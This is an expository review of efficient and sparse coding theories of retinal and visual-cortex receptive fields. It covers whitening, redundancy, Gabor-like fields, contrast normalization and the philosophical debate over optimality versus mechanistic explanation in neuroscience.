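If surrounds exist to remove correlations, they might grow stronger when the input becomes more correlated. In *Transformation of Stimulus Correlations by the Retina*, Simmons and colleagues (2013) found that surrounds were only slightly stronger for flicker with correlations in both space and time than for white noise. When the flicker had only spatial correlations, which are the ones a surround should remove, the change was barely significant.

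Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, found a clearer change in marmoset monkeys. They fitted linear-nonlinear models to the responses of 172 ganglion cells, separately for white noise and natural movies. The surrounds were stronger with movies in all four groups of cells. Lesica, Jin and colleagues (2007) had found a similar change in the cat's thalamus, where the centers also grew larger.

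Vystrčilová and colleagues then calculated how much the fields would flatten the spectrum of the movies. The effect was negligible in three of the four groups. In the fourth, the on-parasol cells, fields measured with white noise flattened the spectrum by about 3 percent and fields measured with movies by about 10 percent. An artificial filter designed for whitening, with a center of the same size, flattened it by 88 percent. So the surrounds change in the direction that efficient coding predicts, but they do very little of the whitening that was supposed to explain them. However, the calculation treats each field as a linear filter, and the researchers measured the two versions of the field with different stimuli, so some of the apparent change may come from the method.

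### When redundancy is efficient

Efficient coding allows some redundancy, because noise can make it useful for several cells to carry overlapping signals. A fair test therefore compares the retina with the best code possible given noise, rather than with perfect decorrelation. Eizaburo Doi and colleagues made this comparison in 2012 for the four main types of ganglion cell in the primate retina. They measured how strongly each cone, a daylight photoreceptor, drives each ganglion cell. They then calculated which connections would transmit the most information about natural images, given the same number of cells, total response variance and total connection strength.

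The real connections transmitted about 80 percent as much information as the optimal ones. Cells of the same type were about 30 percent redundant in the retina, and the optimal model had a similar level of redundancy, so the remaining correlations between these cells were not a sign of inefficiency. The comparison covers only the spatial part of the response and treats the cells as linear, which leaves out the thresholds that produced most of the decorrelation in Pitkow and Meister's experiment.

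Eyes keep still for a fraction of a second and then jump, so the whole image on the retina changes at once. The earlier experiments had left this out. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) included it by moving photographs across isolated marmoset retinas, following the recorded eye movements of marmosets looking at natural scenes. They studied on- and off-center versions of two common cell types, the parasol cell and the midget cell, which has a smaller receptive field.

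Off-midget cells removed most of the correlations, as the theory predicts, but On-parasol cells removed almost none, and neighboring On-parasol cells often fired together. More than 20 percent of the information in a single parasol cell's response could be redundant with that of a close neighbor. For example, if two cells carry 10 bits each but only 18 bits together, 2 of each cell's 10 bits are redundant. The same cells had little redundancy when they viewed white noise.

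Karamanlis and colleagues traced the shared firing to the subunits whose signals ganglion cells add up. Because each subunit has its own threshold, the bright points in a fine texture can make an on-parasol cell fire even if the average brightness has not changed. A jump of the eye brings the texture to many such cells at once. Off-parasol cells respond to the dark points in the same way, so on- and off-cells can fire together. Models with subunits reproduced this effect, but models with a single linear filter did not. In mice, three of four related cell types also showed correlated firing, and the fourth removed most of the correlation.

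In Pitkow and Meister's experiment, nonlinear processing had reduced correlations. Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, had predicted from fitted models that most decorrelation happens at the threshold of the bipolar cell's synapse, where the subunits' thresholds act. The two results are compatible because they concern different stimuli. A threshold makes two cells less likely to fire at the same moment when inputs vary smoothly and independently of gaze, but when the eye jumps and brings texture into many receptive fields at once, thresholds inside those fields let all the cells respond.

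The redundancy that Doi and colleagues found was part of the best way to deal with noise, but noise explains the correlations between marmoset cells poorly. On-parasol cells were the most correlated type and also the most reliable, so they needed redundancy least. Karamanlis and colleagues suggest that shared firing helps the brain distinguish a texture from a change in brightness, since both could affect any single cell in the same way. They acknowledge that the correlations might still be efficient if parasol and midget cells are considered together. They also point out that a surround as sensitive to texture as the center could remove the correlations. Real surrounds may lack this sensitivity, and efficient coding would need to explain why.

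Most of these experiments used retinas in a dish or anesthetized animals, which may make the theory look better supported than it is. In awake mice, ganglion cells generally fire at a high rate even without a particular stimulus, according to *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina*. This is hard to reconcile with a code meant to use few spikes.

### Two types or forty

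Meister accepts that efficient coding explains several general features of the retina: its surrounds, its preference for changes over time, and its division into on- and off-pathways. But he objects that removing redundancy requires only two types of ganglion cell, one on and one off, while the retina has about 40. He also questions the assumption that the retina should preserve as much information as it can. The cones can transmit about a billion bits per second, but perception extracts only about 10, so the visual system has to discard nearly all of that information. Meister thinks the retina probably begins this selection.

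The discrepancy may arise partly because most efficient coding models give each cell a single linear filter and a response curve. As Virgili and Marre point out, different types of ganglion cell can look nearly identical in such a model, because they differ mainly in how they respond to complex stimuli. A more flexible model could capture these differences, but it would have so many adjustable parameters that several solutions might be equally good, and the real retina might not be among them.

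Another reply is to keep information as the objective but optimize the population for moving images instead of still ones, as Samuel Ocko and colleagues did in 2018 and Na Young Jun and colleagues did in 2022. In Jun's model, new cell types appeared as the population grew, differing in field size and in their responses over time. Such models can explain why some cells respond briefly to a change and others for as long as it lasts, and they partly reproduce the differences between parasol and midget cells. However, they produce far fewer cell types than the retina has.

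Młynarski suggests that different types of ganglion cells may have different objectives even when they respond to the same scene. When contrast suddenly changes, for instance, a cell often cannot both encode each new stimulus accurately and signal the change quickly. In 2021, Młynarski and Ann Hermundstad modeled cells that balanced these two goals differently. Some model cells became less sensitive after a change in contrast and others more sensitive, as real ganglion cells do.

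Virgili and Marre propose objectives based on behavior. In their view, each visual task uses several cell types, and each type may serve several tasks. A cell that serves very many tasks does so best by transmitting general information about the image, so efficient coding should describe it well. Parasol and midget cells may be examples, although the redundancy of parasol cells is evidence against this. For a cell that serves only a few tasks, the theorist has to identify what information those tasks require. A mouse hunting a cricket, for example, needs to know where the cricket is.

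This reply also changes what counts as noise. For a cell that signals how the whole scene is moving, changes in lighting or local shadows are as unhelpful as random variation in the photoreceptors. Treating them as noise in the simplified filter would mean raising N² even in bright daylight, which would shift the best field toward averaging. Virgili and Marre cite work on the fly in which the best motion detector took a very different form once the calculation treated everything irrelevant to the motion as noise.

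A theorist could invent a suitable task for any receptive field after measuring it. Experiments can limit this by disabling one cell type and observing which behavior suffers. In mice, interfering with one type of off cell alters the escape from an approaching shadow, which supports the idea that the cell serves that task. The same type also responds distinctively when an image reappears after an eye movement, so escape is probably not its only use.

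Noise can also explain connections that seem to have no purpose. Starburst amacrine cells, which produce the inhibition behind direction selectivity, also inhibit one another. In a 2016 study, Qiang Chen and colleagues found that on-type ganglion cells could signal the direction of a bar on a plain background without this mutual inhibition, but needed it when the background flickered with random noise.

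## Simple cells and sparse coding: several theories that predict one shape

Whitening can account for round fields if one also assumes that fields are compact, but it does not explain why simple cells in the cortex have striped ones. It depends only on correlations between pairs of points, and a line or an edge is a pattern among many points. Suppose that an image has three pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and that only the combinations 000, 011, 101 and 110 occur, all equally often. Any two pixels are then uncorrelated, like two coin tosses, but together they always determine the third. These images therefore have no correlations for whitening to remove, just like random noise.

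Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, also used a picture of squiggly lines to show that pairwise correlations don't capture line structure. They generated one image that matched the picture's statistics for all pairs of pixels within 8 pixels of each other, and another that matched its statistics for blocks of 3 by 3 pixels. Only the second reproduced the short, oriented pieces of line. Pairwise correlations determine how much power each grating in an image has, but not its phase. At a sharp edge, gratings of many frequencies line up in phase, and scrambling the phases destroys the edge without changing the correlations.

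Whitening also leaves a wide choice of filters, as the earlier example of two uncorrelated cells showed. If C is the matrix of covariances between pixels, and each row of a matrix W is one filter, whitening requires only that WᵀW = C⁻¹. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, compared three solutions on patches of photographs of trees and leaves, each 12 pixels wide and 12 high:

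| Further requirement | Resulting filters | Average kurtosis of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Filters at right angles to each other (principal components) | Gratings that cover the whole patch | 3.74 |
| W is symmetric | Center-surround fields with a center one pixel wide | 4.5 |
| Outputs are as independent as possible | Small fields, most of them oriented | 10.04 |

Kurtosis measures how often an output is either near zero or very large. For an output u with mean zero, it is ⟨u⁴⟩/⟨u²⟩² − 3, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution. An output that is 0 nine times out of ten, and otherwise +1 or −1 equally often, has a kurtosis of 7.

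### Describing an image with few patterns

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, also from 1996, derived striped fields from the conjecture that any natural image consists of a few elements from a large repertoire. They described each image patch as a weighted sum of patterns:

I(x, y) = Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y)

The patterns φ_i are the same for all images, while the activities a_i change from one image to the next. A good set of patterns and activities has a low cost:

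E = Σ_x,y [I(x, y) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y)]² + λ Σ_i S(a_i/σ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, in which σ is a scaling constant and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of S(x), namely |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), and found similar patterns with all of them. Their program worked as follows:

1. It started with random patterns.
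2. For each image patch, it held the patterns fixed and adjusted the activities until the cost almost stopped falling.
3. After every 100 patches, it changed each pattern slightly in proportion to the average of a_i(I − Î), where Î is the reconstructed image. A pattern therefore absorbed some of what the code had missed while its unit was active.
4. It rescaled the patterns so that all activities kept the same variance. Otherwise it could have evaded the penalty by making the patterns larger and the activities smaller.

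A two-pixel example shows why the penalty favors some patterns over others. Suppose the available patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The first two reproduce the image (1, 1) with activities of 1 and 1, a total of 2. The third reproduces it alone with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, so a penalty on total activity favors the third. For the image (1, 0), the first pattern is best, with an activity of 1. If images like (1, 1) are common, including the third pattern lowers the average penalty.

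If the penalty were the sum of the squared activities, it would favor spreading activity across patterns. The penalty for representing (1, 1) would be 2 with the first two patterns and 2 with the third alone, but only 1 with all three at activities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the patterns were small, oriented and tuned to a limited range of spatial frequencies. The activities had a kurtosis of 20, compared with 7 for random patterns, and the squared reconstruction error was 10 percent of the images' variance.

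A unit's pattern is what it contributes to the reconstruction, which differs from its receptive field. To find the receptive fields, Olshausen and Field mapped each unit's response with single spots, much as a physiologist would. The fields resembled the patterns but were somewhat smaller, because the penalty makes each unit more selective. When they tested the method on artificial images, it recovered single pixels from images made of a few bright pixels, and gratings from images made of a few gratings. The striped fields therefore come from the structure of the photographs rather than from the method alone.

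### Other derivations of striped fields

Bell and Sejnowski reached similar fields without a penalty on activity. They looked for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, so that the probability of any combination of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities:

p(u₁, u₂, …, u_n) = p(u₁) p(u₂) … p(u_n)

This is a much stronger condition than zero correlation, and the three pixels in the earlier example don't meet it. Their program passed each output through an S-shaped curve and adjusted the filters to maximize the entropy of the results, spreading them as evenly as possible over all combinations. The method implicitly assumes sparseness, because the curve suits outputs with sharply peaked distributions. The resulting 144 filters, called independent components, were mostly oriented. They were concentrated at fine scales, but the method produced patterns at several scales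 when Bell and Sejnowski used images Olshausen had prepared with a different filter.

John Daugman's argument, published in 1985, uses no images at all. He extended the uncertainty principle, which Marr and Hildreth had used to justify their blur, to two dimensions:

Δx Δy Δf_x Δf_y ≥ 1/(16π²)

Daugman measured the spread in frequency around the filter's preferred frequency, whereas Marr and Hildreth measured it from zero. By his measure, a filter with stripes can reach the limit on joint sharpness in position and frequency. The filters that reach it are Gabor functions. (Strictly, this takes a pair of them with phases 90 degrees apart, treated as one filter with complex weights.) A plain Gaussian blob also reaches the limit, as does a Gabor function with twenty stripes, so the argument explains why Gabor functions fit simple cells but not why their receptive fields have the number of stripes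 they do.

Singer, Teramoto and colleagues (*Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*, 2018) trained networks to predict the next few moments of natural video. The units developed oriented fields, and their responses over time closely matched those of real cells. No theory of still images can explain this timing. Networks trained the same way on natural sounds developed fields like those of auditory cortex. Networks that predicted better also had more realistic fields.

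Two theories of other receptive fields lead to similar shapes. Lindeberg derives them by requiring receptive fields to match across views, and Karklin and Simoncelli's model of the retina produces them when noise is low.

### Where the predictions miss

Olshausen and Field compared two average properties of their model's receptive fields with published measurements of simple cells. The model's fields had a spatial-frequency bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 in real cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times in real cells. Olshausen and Field considered these values reasonably similar. But if both bandwidths were measured at half the peak sensitivity, a Gabor function with the narrower bandwidth has about a third more cycles under its envelope, and so more visible stripes.

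Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, compared whole populations. Ringach showed macaques a rapid series of random gratings, fitted a Gabor function to each cell's field, and kept the 70 cells for which the eyes had stayed still enough. Two numbers summarize the shape of each field:

n_x = σ_x f and n_y = σ_y f

The values n_x and n_y give the width and length of the envelope in cycles of the field's stripes. For example, a field with σ_x = 0.1 degrees and f = 4 cycles per degree has n_x = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Round blobs have values near zero, and fields with many long stripes have high values.

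The macaque cells lay roughly along a curve from blobs to long fields with many stripes. Independent components were nearly all the same shape, and sparse coding produced somewhat more variety, but most fields from both methods had more stripes than the real ones. Neither method produced many blob-like fields with broad orientation tuning, which are common in the monkey. Sparse coding did better on symmetry, since its fields tended to have an excitatory region on one side of a central boundary and an inhibitory region on the other, as did the most sharply tuned macaque cells.

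Ringach left open the possibility that the principles were right, because the predicted shapes also depend on the choice of images, how they are filtered beforehand and the algorithm used to find the patterns. Later models supported this caution. In 2007, Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer predicted the full range of shapes with a stricter form of sparseness, which limits the number of active units rather than their total activity. In their network and in Olshausen and Field's, however, each connection requires information about the fields of distant units. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, obtained the same diversity from a network of spiking units in which each connection uses only locally available information.

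Sparse coding also predicts that neural activity is sparse, and recordings give this mixed support. In 2000, William Vinje and Jack Gallant reported that cells in the first visual area of awake macaques responded more sparsely when a natural scene extended beyond their receptive fields. But if the cortex learns a sparse code, its activity should become sparser with experience, and in 2009 Pietro Berkes, Benjamin White and József Fiser found the opposite in ferrets watching natural movies. In rats, activity was sparser under anesthesia than when the animals were awake, which is hard to explain if the waking cortex actively increases sparseness.

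### Why a match favors none of the theories

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, offer a mathematical reason why such different theories agree. They show that sparse coding, independent components and an older model of changing synapses can all use one kind of learning rule:

Δw ∝ x f(w · x)

Here x is the list of a unit's inputs, w is the list of its weights, and f is a function that differs between theories. When the overall strength of the weights is limited, the rule moves them toward the values that maximize the average of F(w · x) over many images, where F is the integral of f.

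A comparison of two filters shows why the choice of curve matters so little. Suppose that their outputs have the same variance, as they would after whitening, but that one has a bell-shaped distribution and the other a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails:

| Average over many images | Bell-shaped output | Sharply peaked output |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the output | 1 | 1 |
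| Absolute value of the output | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Fourth power of the output | 3 | 6 |

Minimizing total activity favors the peaked output, and so does maximizing the fourth power. Squares do not distinguish the two outputs, which is why pairwise correlations are not enough. On natural images, small oriented filters have the most sharply peaked outputs, so almost any objective that favors such peaks produces these filters. Brito and Gerstner confirmed this for five different curves. When they reversed the sign of f, the rule favored the least peaked outputs instead, and the fields became random patterns. They concluded that the statistics and preprocessing of the images largely determine the fields' shape, and that oriented fields can develop even if the network's activity is not sparse.

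This is a case of underdetermination, and it limits what anyone can infer from the match between a theory and the cells:

1. Sparse coding, independence and prediction all lead to small, oriented fields when applied to natural scenes.
2. An observation favors one theory over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second.
3. Therefore, the discovery of small, oriented fields in the cortex does not favor any of these theories over the others.

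The match is still evidence against theories that predict other shapes, such as those based on principal components. It also supports the idea shared by these three theories that simple cells are adapted to structure in natural scenes that pairwise correlations do not capture.

Some of the agreement is also unsurprising, because the theories overlap. In 1996, Olshausen and Field expected that a search for independent outputs would give similar results, and Bell and Sejnowski attributed the resemblance to both methods producing perhaps the sparsest outputs possible. Temporal prediction is a more serious rival to sparse coding, because it gives simple cells a different purpose even where it predicts the same receptive fields. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* (2023) explains that sparse coding aims to represent all of the current input efficiently,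 whereas temporal prediction keeps only the features that help to predict what comes next.

This is a problem for Marr's argument. He expected the task to explain why a cell has one response rather than another. If several tasks have the same best response, deriving the receptive field from any one of them shows that the field suits that task, but not that the task is the reason for the field.

### Looking for evidence that separates them

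Defenders of a theory can test whether it predicts properties that nobody used in building it. *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* (2025) applies temporal prediction to the connections between cortical cells. Cells with similar orientation preferences tend to connect to each other, and sparse coding models can reproduce this. According to this study, nobody has shown that they also reproduce the different connections of excitatory and inhibitory cells, or the responses of complex cells. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* (2026) reports that a layered version of the predictive model matched responses in the visual cortex better than other normative models did.

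Such comparisons are better evidence than another set of Gabor functions, but they are not decisive. A sparse coding model may be able to do things that no one has yet shown it can do, and researchers may put more effort into their own model than into its rivals. Singer and colleagues found a link between good prediction and realistic fields, but this would favor prediction over sparse coding only if networks that become better at sparse coding did not also acquire more realistic fields.

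Fitting a whole population of cells is harder than fitting a typical cell. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* (2012) explains that the standard form of the older synaptic model produces fields that look realistic individually. As a population, however, they are too elongated, and most are vertical or horizontal, which leaves gaps in the range of orientations.

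*Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (2013) compared three models on the same image patches. The shared patches mattered because Bell and Sejnowski's results had changed with how the images were prepared. One model assumed that patterns hide each other, as objects in a scene do, instead of adding together. All three produced many Gabor-like fields, but they differed significantly in the share of round ones.

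But a mismatch of this kind usually refutes one version of a theory, not its underlying principle, as Rehn and Sommer's stricter penalty showed. The measurements can also differ between studies. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* (2024) mapped fields in cats using natural images. Cells with low values of n_x and n_y followed Ringach's curve, but the others were scattered, and few or none had the most stripes. The difference may be due to the species or the use of natural images instead of gratings.

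The most direct test is to change what a young animal sees. If its cortex adapts to the statistics of its input, then a theory trained on the altered input should predict the altered fields. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, tried this for six kinds of abnormal rearing that other researchers had already studied in cats. They filtered pairs of photographs, one for each eye, to imitate each condition. The right-hand column gives results for one of their models, which calculates the probability of an image by multiplying one factor per unit:

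| Rearing | Cats | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes see mainly one orientation | More cells prefer that orientation | The same |
| One eye sees horizontal lines, the other vertical | Fewer cells respond to both eyes, and most prefer the orientation their eye saw | The same, but a smaller loss of binocular cells |
| One eye covered | Almost no cells respond to the covered eye | No cell responds more to the covered eye |
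| Eyes covered in turn | 91 percent of cells respond to only one eye in Hubel and Wiesel's experiment | 89 percent |
| One eye covered most of the time | Both eyes keep their responses, but depth perception is poor | Both eyes keep their responses, with fewer binocular cells |
| Eyes point in different directions | Around 80 percent of cells respond to only one eye | Only 2 percent respond about equally to both |

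These results are good evidence that the input shapes the fields, which a match with normal animals could not show. However, they do not identify the objective, because Hunt and colleagues matched the cats about as well using independent components or a simple method that sorts patches into clusters. The methods differed clearly only when one eye was covered most of the time. In that case, independent components produced a weaker recovery for the deprived eye, which may be because this model had only half as many units to allocate.

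In the first two conditions in the table, Hunt and colleagues mixed in 10 percent normal images because many oriented fields collapsed without them. They suggest that the normal images may stand in for the structure a kitten's cortex has before its eyes open.

Hunt and colleagues proposed raising animals on visual noise made of independent points, most of them faint and a few very bright or very dark. The model in the table predicts tiny receptive fields, mostly without a preferred orientation, and the fields stay tiny even if half of the input is natural images. Ordinary noise with a bell-shaped distribution has much less effect in this model. The clustering method also predicts a large change, but when natural images are mixed in, many of its fields respond to broad, gradual changes in brightness instead. The experiment would mainly test whether sparse structure in the input drives development.

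A variation on this experiment might distinguish sparse coding from prediction. If every point changed at random from one moment to the next, the past would contain almost no information about the future, so prediction alone would not favor tiny fields. Sparse coding still would, because each image would still consist of a few strong points.

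## Whether an optimality explanation is a kind of mechanistic explanation

Efficient coding and sparse coding derive a receptive field as the best solution to a problem, much as biologists explain some evolved traits by showing that they are optimal. Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about whether such a derivation is a separate kind of explanation or part of an account of the cell's mechanism, and they have used the standard formulas for receptive fields as test cases.

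### The mapping requirement

A model can predict a phenomenon well without explaining it. As Brun, Konsman and Polger (2024) note in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, even though one can calculate either from the other. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, apply a similar distinction to models of the brain, arguing that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if there is a plausible mapping between elements of the model and elements of the mechanism.

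Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, divides this requirement into two parts. The model's variables must correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the parts. Applied to the difference of Gaussians, the argument runs as follows:

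1. A model explains a cell's behavior only to the extent that its variables and equations map onto the parts and causal relations that produce the behavior.
2. The difference of Gaussians reproduces a ganglion cell's responses, but its variables do not stand for parts of the retina.
3. Therefore the difference of Gaussians describes the receptive field without explaining it.

On this view, only a model of how the circuit gives the field its shape would be explanatory. Manu and colleagues' model of the salamander retina comes much closer to meeting this requirement than the difference of Gaussians, because it has separate terms for the horizontal and amacrine cells instead of a single surround term for both.

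Premise 2 is therefore a matter of degree, since even that single term corresponds loosely to the retina's sideways connections. Kaplan's version of the requirement includes the phrase "to the extent that", which allows partial mappings. The version he wrote with Craver omits the phrase, so a strict reader could take it to require that every variable map onto something.

Kaplan also points to how models have improved. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike, based on how easily sodium and potassium ions cross the cell's membrane. Researchers did not discover the channels that let the ions through until later. Craver has argued that the equations summarized the data and that the channels supplied the explanation.

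### Asking why a cell has a Gabor-like field

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta rejects premise 1. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (Chirimuuta, 2014) borrows a distinction from a textbook by Peter Dayan and Larry Abbott. Descriptive models characterize what neurons do, mechanistic models show how they do it, and interpretative models address why they do it. For example, someone could know how a neuron produces a spike without knowing that spikes are for transmitting information.

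According to Chirimuuta, an interpretative model leaves out biological detail to describe how a cell processes information, and it helps explain why the cell should process it that way. The Gabor function is her clearest example, because none of its variables refers to a part of a neuron or circuit. To explain why simple cells have such fields, she cites Daugman's argument that Gabor functions minimize the joint uncertainty about a pattern's position and spatial frequency. She argues that if the cortex did not need information about spatial frequency, its fields would minimize uncertainty about position alone. Under the uncertainty principle, they could then shrink to tiny spots.

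This explanation is incomplete, because Daugman's argument leaves the number of stripes open. Sparse coding gives a more definite answer.

The example also shows that a formula is different from an explanation that uses it. The Gabor function by itself is just a curve that fits the data. Any explanation of why the field suits the cell comes from the argument that no other kind of filter does better. Likewise, the difference of Gaussians only describes the fields of ganglion cells, whereas Atick and Redlich derived a center-surround filter from noise and the statistics of images. Kaplan can therefore be right about the formulas even if premise 1 is false.

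### Contrast normalization

Chirimuuta's other case is a model of simple cells that David Heeger published in 1992. A simple cell that prefers vertical bars responds less when a horizontal bar is laid over the vertical one. Hubel and Wiesel's proposal cannot explain this, because the extra bar does not take away any of the cell's excitation from the thalamus. In Heeger's model, the activity of neighboring cells divides each cell's response:

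Ē_i = E_i / (σ² + Σ_j E_j)

Here E_i is the excitation that cell i receives from the stimulus, and Ē_i is its response after normalization. The sum covers all cells in the neighborhood, including cell i, and the constant σ² determines the contrast at which the response levels off.

Suppose that σ² is 10 and that the neighborhood has only two cells, one preferring vertical bars and the other horizontal ones:

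| Stimulus | Excitation (vertical cell, horizontal cell) | Response of the vertical cell | Response of the horizontal cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 10, 2 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Vertical bar at higher contrast | 40, 8 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Vertical and horizontal bars together | 12, 12 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Adding the horizontal bar raises the vertical cell's excitation from 10 to 12, but its response falls from 0.45 to 0.35. The model also helps with the problem that high contrast poses for Hubel and Wiesel's proposal. When the excitation quadruples, the vertical cell still responds five times as strongly as the horizontal one, so the cells keep their preferences.

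The equation does not specify what carries out the division. In 1994, Heeger and Matteo Carandini proposed shunting inhibition, in which inhibitory inputs make the membrane leakier and so weaken the effect of excitation. If that were right, a drug that blocks the inhibitory transmitter GABA should abolish the suppression, but it does not. Carandini and Heeger then considered other mechanisms, and the equation still fit the data.

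By 2012, researchers had applied the same equation to the retina, the auditory cortex, the control of eye movements, attention, and the sense of smell in insects. Carandini and Heeger called normalization a canonical neural computation, a standard operation used in many places in the brain, but thought it unlikely that one mechanism was responsible everywhere. Louie and Glimcher (2019) likewise conclude that the form of information processing is conserved, rather than its biological implementation.

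Chirimuuta therefore argues that a more detailed model would be worse for some purposes, because it would hide what these circuits have in common. The circuits do not share a mechanism, so she explains their similarity by their common need to transmit information. Neurons can often transmit more information when their neighbors' average activity reduces their firing. For instance, in simulations that Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli published in 2001, normalization reduced redundancy between model neurons in both vision and hearing.

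But the needs may be as varied as the mechanisms. Wajnerman Paz (2017), in *Pluralistic Mechanism*, points out that normalization keeps the retina sensitive over a huge range of light levels and helps a fly recognize a smell at any concentration. In one area of visual cortex, it helps extract the direction of motion from the activity of many cells. In attention, it may select the most active group of neurons. If these systems have no single need in common, a shared need cannot explain why normalization is so widespread.

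This is a good objection to explaining normalization by a single need. However, normalization might be common in brains for the same reason knives are common in kitchens: it is useful for many jobs. That would still explain it by its usefulness, but a theorist would have to show separately for each job that normalization does it well.

### Sketches, histories and compatible explanations

One could defend the mapping requirement by treating normalization as a mechanism sketch, Craver's term for a model that identifies some parts of a mechanism but covers the gaps with words such as "inhibit" or "encode." The sum in Heeger's equation would then stand for inhibition from neighboring cells, and later research would explain how the inhibition works.

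Wajnerman Paz also regards the equation as mechanistic, but denies that it is a sketch. Researchers know several biological ways for neurons to carry out the division, so ignorance is not why the equation omits them. It includes only what makes a difference to the suppression. Without the division, the vertical cell in the example would not respond less when the second bar appeared, but it would still respond less if one biological means of division replaced another.

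This account convincingly explains how the suppression arises, but not why a cell should divide its response at all. The account is also harder to extend to the Gabor function. In Reid and Alonso's recordings, on-center cells in the thalamus mostly connect to a simple cell where the formula would place an on-strip. A mechanist could therefore read the formula as a rough map of the cell's inputs, but that map would show only how the field arises.

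The mechanists have also become more tolerant of abstraction. Chirimuuta attributes to Kaplan the assumption that, other things being equal, a more detailed model explains better. Brun and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Craver and Kaplan reject this assumption. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose a version of the mapping requirement that gives abstraction a central role. They point out that researchers already have to discard some details to compare data from different animals. For example, no two retinas have identical cells in identical places, so even a general claim about on-center cells ignores some differences.

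Another reply is that why a cell has its field is a question about the cell's history. Mechanists distinguish constitutive explanations, which show how a system's parts produce its behavior, from etiological ones, which trace earlier causes. Explaining how a cell assembles a protein is constitutive, while explaining what led to the protein being there is etiological. Kaplan's requirement applies only to constitutive explanations, so efficient coding would not be a counterexample if it were an etiological explanation.

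Chirimuuta accepts part of this comparison. She likens efficient coding to what the biologist Ernst Mayr called ultimate explanations, which cite the evolutionary causes of a trait rather than its present workings. But an efficient coding explanation assumes only that some process during evolution, development or recent experience tends to improve the code, without identifying the particular causes. Wajnerman Paz agrees that this assumption is too general to make the explanation etiological, because the explanation relies mostly on the optimization itself.

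Finally, one can accept both kinds of explanation. Chirimuuta treats them as perspectives suited to different purposes. Someone developing a drug needs to know the mechanism, while someone reconstructing what a person saw from a brain scan needs to know what the visual cortex computes. Wajnerman Paz also defends pluralism but adds that every efficient coding explanation is at least partly mechanistic. To explain a real cell, a theorist must calculate the best strategy and also show that the cell uses it.

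One of Wajnerman Paz's examples is a calculation by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin (2001) of the energy it takes to represent 100 different conditions. If each condition has its own cell, the brain needs 100 cells. If a pair of active cells represents each condition, 15 cells are enough, because they form 105 different pairs. With three active cells at a time, 10 cells give 120 combinations. Let R be the energy that every cell uses at rest and A the extra energy that an active cell uses:

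| Active cells per condition | Total energy | At 0.62 spikes a second (A = R) | At 4 spikes a second (A = 6.4R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 100R + A | 101R | 106.4R |
| 2 of 15 | 15R + 2A | 17R | 27.8R |
| 3 of 10 | 10R + 3A | 13R | 29.2R |

Three active cells use less energy than two at the lower firing rate, but more at the higher rate. To find out whether real neurons follow this strategy, researchers have to record from many cells and work out how each contributes to the representation. Wajnerman Paz counts the result as a mechanistic explanation, with the neurons as the parts.

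That is plausible for a population, but less so for a single cell. Dan and colleagues tested whitening by comparing the spectra of movies and spike trains, without tracing any connections. By Kaplan's standard, their result describes what the cells do. Efficient coding therefore needs an accurate description of the cells, but not always an account of the mechanism. It still depends on mechanisms through its constraints. The values of R and A, for example, come from the physical workings of neurons.

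### What would have been different

In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward proposed that an explanation should show how the thing it explains would have been different if conditions had been different. Since mechanists such as Kaplan accept this test, it offers a fair way to compare the two sides. The table applies it to the center-surround field:

| What changes | Difference of Gaussians | Circuit account | Efficient coding |
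|---|---|---|---|
| The stripes in a grating become finer | Predicts the cell's response | Predicts the cell's response | Predicts how the best filter would respond |
| An amacrine cell loses its influence | No answer | The surround weakens | No answer about the field, but can estimate how much information is lost |
| Dim light makes the input noisier | No answer | An answer only if the account includes adaptation to the dark | The best field has a wider center and a shallower surround |
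| Neighboring points in scenes are no longer correlated | No answer | An answer only if the account includes adaptation or development | The best field no longer needs a surround to remove correlations |
| The cell has a different task | No answer | No answer | A different best field, if the theorist can state the new task |

The difference-of-Gaussians model does better on this test than Kaplan's verdict suggests. It explains why a large spot produces a weaker response than a small one, but not why the field has a surround.

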